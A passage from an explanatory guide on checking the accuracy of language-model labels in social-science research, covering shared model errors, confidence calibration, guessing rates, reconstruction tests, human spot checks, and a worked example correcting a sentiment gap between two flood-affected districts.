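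More elaborate statistical methods, such as the Dawid–Skene model, estimate each labeller's error rates from the pattern of agreement among several labellers. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) points out that these methods also assume that labellers' errors are independent given the true label, and that language models violate this assumption because they share training data and have similar designs.

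How far models share errors varies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open-weight models judge whether statements were true. If two models have error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the share of items on which both are wrong is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The shared-error column above corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. Gorbett and colleagues found about 0.25 for the models' text answers to false statements. At 0.25, two models that are each 90% accurate would both be wrong on about 3% of items, and 96% of the answers they agreed on would be right. The models in the study were often less than 90% accurate, and up to 37% of the statements that two models accepted were false.

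Stronger models may share more of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to give the same answer when both were wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

Choosing models from different companies gives limited protection against shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity instead of its text. With one type of probe, pairing different model families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A second model's accuracy therefore matters at least as much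 as which company made it.

A larger panel has the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. An analyst without reference answers doesn't know which model is best, so a vote may still be a sensible way to choose labels, but it isn't evidence that the labels are right.

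Disagreement is easier to interpret. If two models disagree on 8% of yes-or-no items, one of them must be wrong on each of those items, so their average error rate is at least 4%. In the shared-error example, the actual average is 10%.

Gorbett and colleagues also looked for contradictions by giving models pairs of statements of which exactly one was true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. An analyst could ask, in separate requests, whether a post supports vaccination and whether it doesn't.

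This check revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' text answers, after an adjustment for the models' tendency to say yes. It missed the rest because a model that accepts the false statement and rejects the true one doesn't contradict itself.

### Asking how confident the model is

A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. Of all the labels given with 80% confidence, for example, about 80% should be correct. To measure this, researchers usually sort the answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. With $n_b$ of the $N$ answers in group $b$, the expected calibration error is

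$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Suppose a model labels 200 posts with 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right, then labels 100 posts with 60% confidence and gets 60% right. Its calibration error is about 0.067, because its confidence differs from its accuracy by 0.10 on two-thirds of the posts and matches it on the rest.

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, measured calibration on 15 labelling tasks, including emotion, ideology and politeness. They asked 19 language models to state their confidence from 0 to 100. The best-calibrated model had a median calibration error of 0.066, and the top three were all Claude models.

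Jev, a decision model, returns a probability for each label instead of text. Its median error was 0.157, lower than that of the other 16 language models tested. On the typical task, labels that Jev gave with at least 90% confidence were right 81.5% of the time, less often than the stated confidence implied.

Jev's confidence scores were useless on one task, judging empathy in messages between people offering each other support. Only 38% of its most confident labels were right, which is close to chance. Ibrahim and Zaki could detect this only because they had reference labels, since nothing in the scores indicated it.

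Good calibration on one task is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on another. *Beyond Hard Labels* notes that calibration also varies with the prompt and with how the analyst asks for confidence scores. An analyst can adjust overconfident scores, but *IFRS Compliance Verification* points out that the standard method for doing this also needs reference answers.

### How often models guess

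Some models rarely admit that they don't know an answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from a firm that compares AI models, measures this with what it calls the hallucination rate:

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partial answers} + \text{questions not attempted}}$$

The rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort.

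GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't answer correctly, so it doesn't mean that most of its answers are wrong. Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and give no partial answers. The first, with a rate of 59%, gets 236 wrong and declines 164, while the second, with a rate of 4%, gets 16 wrong and declines 384. When they give an answer, the first is right 72% of the time and the second 97%.

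A low rate doesn't show that a model knows much, since a model that declined almost every question could also score 4%. A model with a high rate may still know a lot. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, answered more questions correctly than any model except Claude Fable 5.2.

The rate matters most when a model has to recall facts, such as the coordinates of a village. It is a poor guide to how well a model labels sentiment, because the text to be labelled is in the prompt. An analyst can test a model's tendency to guess by adding invented place names to a geocoding job, after checking that no such places exist, and counting how often the model returns coordinates for them. If it does so for most of them, the fact that it also returns coordinates for a real but obscure village is little evidence that those coordinates are right.

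### Rebuilding a text from its label

Hansen (2026), in *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, a working paper from the US Federal Reserve, proposes a test based on reconstruction. If a label captures what a passage expresses, a model should be able to use it to write similar passages. The test works like this:

1. A model labels a passage, for example as negative.
2. A model writes many new passages with that label. The prompt also describes the subject, length and style of the original.
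3. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, and software calculates the average similarity between the original and the new passages.
4. The software repeats the comparison many times with a generated passage in place of the original. This shows what similarity to expect if the label is right.
5. The label fails if the original's similarity falls in the lowest 5% of those results.

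The test is inconclusive unless two conditions hold. For **backtranslation**, the model must give the passages it generated their intended labels (at least 90% of the time in Hansen's tests). For **separation**, passages written for different labels must differ enough in meaning.

Backtranslation is useful on its own because it shows which labels a model can't tell apart. Hansen tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on five passages, using a five-point sentiment scale. The model labelled two of them "mostly negative", but when it wrote new passages to fit that label, it labelled those "mostly negative" only 5% to 7% of the time.

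The separation condition is weaker than it looks. As Hansen describes it, software measures the similarity between passages written for two labels, then sets the pass mark by simulating the same comparison. Two sets of passages would therefore usually pass even if the labels did not affect the writing. All 55 separation tests on the five example passages passed, including "negative" against "mostly negative".

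The differences in similarity are also small. In one example, from a bank's annual report, the original passage had an average similarity of 0.623 to the new negative passages, just above the pass mark of 0.620. Generated negative and neutral passages had a similarity of 0.596 to each other, so most of the similarity probably came from their shared subject and style.

### What the test found in financial news

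Hansen applied the test to 200 sentences from the Financial PhraseBank. People had agreed unanimously on half of them, while only 50% to 66% had agreed on the others. These are the results for the sentences that met both conditions:

| Human agreement | Sentences | Passed the test | Matched the human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 84 | 82% | 92% |
| 50–66% | 82 | 68% | 65% |

The test and the human labels often disagreed about individual sentences, even though the pass rates look like accuracy figures. Across both groups, the model's label differed from the human one on 36 sentences, and 21 of those labels passed the test. Another 26 labels matched the human label but failed.

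Hansen argues that some of the human labels are questionable. For instance, people labelled a sentence about restructuring costs of €30 million neutral, while the model labelled it negative. The instructions were to judge the likely effect on the share price, so "negative" is easy to defend. But passing the test doesn't show that "negative" is the better label, because "neutral" might have passed too. Running the test on both labels would show whether the result supports one over the other.

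The test can also pass a wrong label if the model makes matching mistakes when it reads and writes. In the extreme case, the model would swap positive and negative both when reading and when writing, which Hansen judges very unlikely.

A misunderstood definition seems a more likely problem. Suppose the codebook defines "negative" as opposition to vaccination, but the model takes it to mean a frightened tone. It would then label the post about the jab negative, and when asked for other negative posts, it might write frightened ones. The label could therefore pass every stage despite being wrong under the codebook.

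Hansen notes that correct labels can also fail because the writing prompt is vague, or because some models may recognise hate speech but refuse to write it.

### Choosing items for human review

All four substitutes can help decide which items a person should read first. The evidence for reconstruction is modest. In Hansen's data, a person reading the 41 sentences that failed would have found 15 of the 36 labels that differed from the human ones, compared with about nine in 41 sentences chosen at random. Reconstruction also needs many more model calls than the other checks.

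Confidence scores and disagreement between models are cheaper checks. When Ibrahim and Zaki kept Jev's confident labels and sent the remaining texts to a language model, the combined labels were at least as accurate as the language model's alone, at a quarter to half the cost. Texts on which models disagree also tend to be ambiguous ones that people label differently.

None of these rankings can support a claim about accuracy, because the items at the bottom of the list can contain errors too. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, deal with this by adding random spot checks. A person reviews every item whose confidence is below a threshold, plus a small random share of the rest. The threshold then changes as errors turn up:

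- **An error in a spot check** raises it a lot, because other confident errors have probably escaped.
- **An error below the threshold** lowers it slightly, because the review caught that one.

The analyst chooses what share of the model's errors may escape review. If the model mislabels 10% of posts and a fifth of those errors escape, 2% of the final labels are wrong. The confidence scores don't have to be calibrated for this to work, though poor scores mean more reviewing. The method assumes that the reviewer is always right.

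The guarantee is useful only for large jobs. With a spot-check rate $\gamma$, a step size $\eta$ that controls how fast the threshold moves, and $n$ expected model errors, the expected share that escapes is within

$$\frac{1/\eta + 1/\gamma}{n}$$

of the target. With 5% spot checks and a step size of 0.01, that is 1.2 percentage points for 10,000 errors but 12 points for 1,000.

For a smaller job, an analyst can combine a list ranked by the model's confidence with a random sample. Suppose a person reads the 500 labels with the lowest confidence out of 10,000 and finds 150 errors, then reads 300 of the other 9,500 at random and finds 12. That implies about 380 errors among the 9,500, so the model's accuracy was about 94.7%, with a 95% interval from roughly 92% to 96%. Without the random sample, the analyst would know only that the model had made at least 150 errors.

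## A worked example: sentiment by district, from posts to estimate

A random sample can also show how errors in labels, places and code combine. In this invented study, a relief agency wants to compare what people in two districts think of its help after a flood. An analyst collects 10,000 posts, half from each district. Of these, 30% of the posts from district A and 40% of those from district B are negative, a gap of 10 percentage points. The analyst doesn't know this and uses a language model to assign each post to a district and label it negative or not.

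### How the gap shrinks to 4.9 points

The model puts 15% of each district's posts in the other district. District A loses 750 of its own posts and gains 750 from district B, so its negative share becomes

$$0.85 \times 30\% + 0.15 \times 40\% = 31.5\%$$

The model then labels the posts with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80. As in the earlier district example, the measured difference between two districts is only 70% of the true difference at these rates.

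| | District A | District B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True negative share | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| After location errors | 31.5% | 38.5% | 7 points |
| After labelling errors too | 42.05% | 46.95% | 4.9 points |

The script adds a separate mistake. It joins the posts to a table of district populations that lists district B twice, so every post from B appears twice and the result has 15,000 rows. Python gives no error message. Even with perfect labels and places, the negative share for the two districts together would rise from 35% to 36.7%:

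$$\frac{5{,}000 \times 30\% + 10{,}000 \times 40\%}{15{,}000} = 36.7\%$$

The duplicate rows don't change either district's share, so the gap looks normal. But district B now seems to have 10,000 posts, which makes the margin of error too narrow. Counting distinct post IDs would catch the mistake, as in the earlier join example.

### What three accuracy figures leave out

The analyst could truthfully report that the model located 85% of posts correctly and labelled the sentiment of 83.5% correctly, and that the script ran without errors. Multiplying the two percentages suggests that about 71% of posts are right on both counts, but only 49% of the gap remains in the estimate.

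A misplaced post affects both districts because it is missing from one and counted in the other. Misplacing 15% of posts therefore removes 30% of the gap between them. Labelling errors remove 30% of what remains, leaving 49% of the original gap (0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49).

The result can be much worse if location errors are related to sentiment. Suppose angry posts from district B often name the agency's head office, which is in district A. The model wrongly assigns 30% of B's negative posts to A, but only 5% of B's other posts. That is still 15% of B's posts, so the location accuracy doesn't change. With perfect labels, 37.5% of the posts assigned to A would now be negative, compared with 32.5% of those assigned to B. Labelling errors then shrink this gap from 5 points to 3.5, but A still wrongly appears more negative than B.

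Such errors occur in real data. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) examines a common method that infers people's ethnicity from their surname and neighbourhood. The method labels Black and Hispanic voters as White more often in richer and more educated areas, which biases estimates of the gaps between ethnic groups.

Collecting more posts reduces only the random part of the error. *SURGE* (2026), a dataset that tracks sentiment on social media over time, estimates that part for an average on a scale from −1 to 1. If a fifth of the labels are wrong and the errors are independent, they typically move the average by less than 0.09 with 100 posts and less than 0.03 with 1,000. Even with a million posts, the flood study would still find a gap of about 4.9 points.

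### Spending 500 hand checks

The agency can pay for 500 hand checks. In each one, a person reads a post and records its label and district without seeing the model's answers.

The analyst should check both the sentiment label and the location of all 500 posts, instead of checking 250 labels and 250 locations. Separate checks would find the same 15% location error rate whether or not the errors were related to sentiment. Checking both together would show that the model had misplaced about 30 of the 100 negative posts from district B, but only seven or eight of the district's other 150 posts.

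The next decision is which posts to check. A standard rule, which *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes, is to divide the posts into groups and give each group a number of checks $n_h$ proportional to

$$N_h\,\sigma_h$$

where $N_h$ is the size of the group and $\sigma_h$ is how much the labels vary within it. In the flood study, the groups could be the four combinations of the model's district and label. If the analyst somehow knew the exact error rates, the best split would be about 284 posts that the model labelled negative and 216 others. But this would narrow the final margin of error only from ±7.4 to ±7.2 points, compared with sampling each group in proportion to its size.

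Proportional sampling also did well in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which estimated GPT-5.5's accuracy on a knowledge test from 200 human labels. Taking equal numbers of answers from each level of model confidence gave a typical error of 4.56 points. Proportional sampling reduced it to 2.46, and the theoretically best split reduced it to 2.41.

Using automatic scores to decide how many checks each group gets can backfire. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) describes a group whose automatic scores were almost all near the maximum. Because there seemed to be little left to learn, the rule cut the group's checks from 25 to five, although human judgements in the group still varied.

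The analyst therefore draws 250 posts at random from those the model assigned to each district. This gives every post a known chance of selection, which the correction below requires.

Having a second person read 50 of the posts would show how often two readers agree. This is worth doing because it would use only a tenth of the budget and widen the margin slightly, from ±7.4 to ±7.8 points.

### Correcting the gap

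Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*, describe a correction that works when a model has predicted several variables, such as both the label and the district. Suppose the checks turn out like this:

1. In the 500 checked posts, the readers' labels and districts give a gap of 12 points.
2. In the same 500 posts, the model's answers give a gap of 7 points.
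3. In the other 9,500 posts, the model's answers give a gap of 4.9 points.

The model found a larger gap in the checked posts than in the rest, which suggests that the sample happened to exaggerate the difference. The correction therefore lowers the readers' figure:

$$\hat\theta = \hat g_{\text{readers}} + \omega\left(\hat g_{\text{model, rest}} - \hat g_{\text{model, checked}}\right) = 12 + 0.43\,(4.9 - 7) \approx 11.1$$

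The weight $\omega$ limits how much the model's answers count, as in the earlier correction for a single district. In this study, the best value is about 0.43.

The margin of error comes from a bootstrap. The software draws 10,000 posts at random from the original 10,000, allowing repeats, and recalculates the estimate. It does this perhaps 2,000 times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Here the range is about 3.7 to 18.5 points, or 11.1 ± 7.4.

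Kluger and colleagues tested the method on housing price data in 10,000 simulations. In each, 1,500 of 40,000 records had accurate values for every variable. Estimates that relied on the predictions were consistently too high. The corrected estimates were right on average and varied less than estimates from the 1,500 accurate records alone.

There is a tempting shortcut. If 49% of the gap survives, the analyst could divide the model's gap by 0.49. The table shows the average result of each method over many repetitions of the flood study:

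| Method | Errors unrelated to sentiment | Angry posts from B moved to A |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answers, uncorrected | 4.9 ± 1.9 | −3.5 ± 1.9 |
| Model's gap divided by 0.49 | 10.0 ± 4.2 | −7.1 ± 4.1 |
| 500 hand checks alone | 10.0 ± 8.3 | 10.0 ± 8.3 |
| Hand checks and model combined | 10.0 ± 7.4 | 10.0 ± 7.6 |

Division gives a much narrower margin because it assumes that the errors follow the same pattern in both districts. When that assumption is false, division makes a wrong answer worse. The combined method doesn't need the assumption, but it is only slightly more precise than the hand checks. For a margin of ±5 points, the analyst would need about 1,100 checks.

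The analyst also has to finalise the prompt before the checks begin. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that such corrections are valid only if the model's predictions are independent of the checked data. Otherwise the interval will be too narrow.

### A decision rule written in advance

Before anyone reads a post, the analyst writes down what will happen after the checks. The script must first pass its tests. The first row of the table that applies then decides:

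| Result of the checks | Decision |
|---|---|
| The 95% interval for the error in the model's gap lies within ±3 points | **Accept** the model's gap |
| The corrected gap has a margin of 8 points or less | **Correct** the gap and report it with its interval |
| The corrected share for both districts together has a margin of 5 points or less | **Narrow the claim** to the whole area |
| None of these | **Label by hand** until a margin is small enough, or publish no estimate |

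These thresholds reflect the agency's needs, and analysts working on another study would choose their own. None of the conditions depends on which district looks more negative or on whether the gap is statistically significant, so the analyst can't use the rule to keep a result because it is welcome.

In the checked posts, the model's gap was 5 points too small, with a margin of ±8.8. That interval is far too wide for the first option, using the uncorrected gap. Even a model that was right 98% of the time on each task would have a margin of about ±3.4 points, so 500 checks can rarely justify that option. The corrected gap has a margin of ±7.4 points, so the analyst reports it. Posts from district B are more negative, by an estimated 4 to 18 points.

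With 20 districts instead of two, each would have only about 25 checks, and a district's share would have a margin of around ±19 points from the checks alone. The third option would then be the realistic one. The share for the whole area doesn't depend on which district a post belongs to, and in the flood study its corrected margin would be about ±3.2 points.

Hemmatian, Hadjarab and colleagues (2026), in *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)*, set a threshold in advance when they built a collection of 527 million Reddit posts about social groups. If readers found that more than 10% of the posts in a sample were irrelevant, the researchers retrained the filter. All six topics eventually met the target, but for skin tone the stricter count found 14 irrelevant comments out of 150 (9.3%), which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%. Requiring the upper end of that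 interval to fall below the threshold would make it less likely that a sample passes by luck.

### What studies that map opinion report

Published studies usually report some check of their labels, but the check is often limited. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) reviewed 50 measurement tasks in 27 papers from eight leading journals. Most compared the model's answers with a reference, but eight had no reported validation. One reference set covered 50 of 68,000 posts. An accuracy of 85% measured on 50 posts has a margin of error of about ±10 percentage points.

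A model can have good overall accuracy without being able to tell sentiments apart. *Bridging the Urban Divide* (Ma, Kamili and colleagues, 2026) mapped sentiment in 29 Californian cities during the January 2025 wildfires. Two people labelled 2,000 tweets, with an agreement (alpha) of 0.763. One of the models tested had an accuracy of 71.4% but an average recall of exactly one third, the same recall it would get by labelling every test tweet neutral.

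The choice of model also changed the map. On a scale from −1 to 1, Pasadena scored −0.61 with the language model Mistral and +0.25 with Ma and colleagues' own best model, which was 77.2% accurate. They suggest the positive score reflects a stronger emergency response there. It seems too early to explain a score when its sign depends on the model. Their model also gave Los Angeles −1, which is possible only if it labelled no tweets there positive.

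Measurements of location error are harder to find. Iacus and Porro (2025), in *Two Americas of Well-Being*, used 2.6 billion geolocated tweets to compare life satisfaction and happiness across US counties. They acknowledge that faulty geotags can put tweets in the wrong county, but describe the mapping procedure without giving an error rate. *Not in My Backyard* (2025), a study of attitudes to homelessness, found coordinates in fewer than 1% of posts. It assigned a location to roughly 80% of users from their profiles, posts and friends, and gave each location a confidence grade. The 80% measures coverage, not how many of the locations are right.

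Hemmatian and colleagues found that their model named the right US state for 75.4% of 6,413 test users. All of these users had mentioned where they lived, and when the researchers removed place names from their posts, accuracy fell to 47.6%. Accuracy for ordinary users probably lies between these two figures. The model gives a broader region when its confidence in any one state is too low.

The researchers' check of their sentiment labels was weaker. Three older sentiment tools labelled between 20% and 64% of the same posts negative. The researchers measured how well the tools agreed with each other and cited accuracy figures from the tools' original tests. They also checked locations and sentiment on separate samples, so the checks can't show whether location errors and sentiment errors are related.

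Some studies compare the final map with outside data. Li describes an index of vaccine acceptance based on about 29 million tweets, which an older type of classifier labelled with 74.4% accuracy. The index was associated with later vaccination rates and with surveys, more strongly in counties with enough active users. This is useful evidence that the index measures something real, but a correlation can't show whether errors have shrunk the differences between counties. If errors halved every difference, the correlation with the survey would stay the same.

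### What to publish and when to check again

The most useful item to publish is a table that sets the readers' district and label against the model's for all the checked posts. In the flood study it would have 16 cells, and anyone could use it to recalculate the error rates and see whether location errors were related to sentiment. The rest of the record should include:

- the question, the decision rule and the date the analyst wrote it
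- how the analyst collected the posts, and how many they removed and why
- the codebook, prompts, model versions, settings and dates
- the place database and district boundaries
- how the analyst chose the checked posts, who read them and how often two readers agreed
- the script, its tests and the row counts at each step
- the uncorrected, hand-checked and corrected estimates, with their intervals

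It should also explain how the script turned the model's output into labels and what happened when the model refused to answer. Only four of the 27 papers that Desai and colleagues reviewed explained how they turned output into labels. One paper discarded posts that had triggered a content filter. Doing so in the flood study could remove the angriest posts.

If the model, the prompt or the place database changes, a new check is needed, and the analyst can rerun the same 500 posts and compare the results with the readers' existing answers. If the codebook or the district boundaries change, people have to review those answers first.

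New material needs a fresh sample because the old error rates may not apply. People may write differently and mention different places during a second flood, on another platform or in another language. A sudden jump in the share of negative posts, or of posts without a district, is also a reason to check again before reporting a change in opinion.
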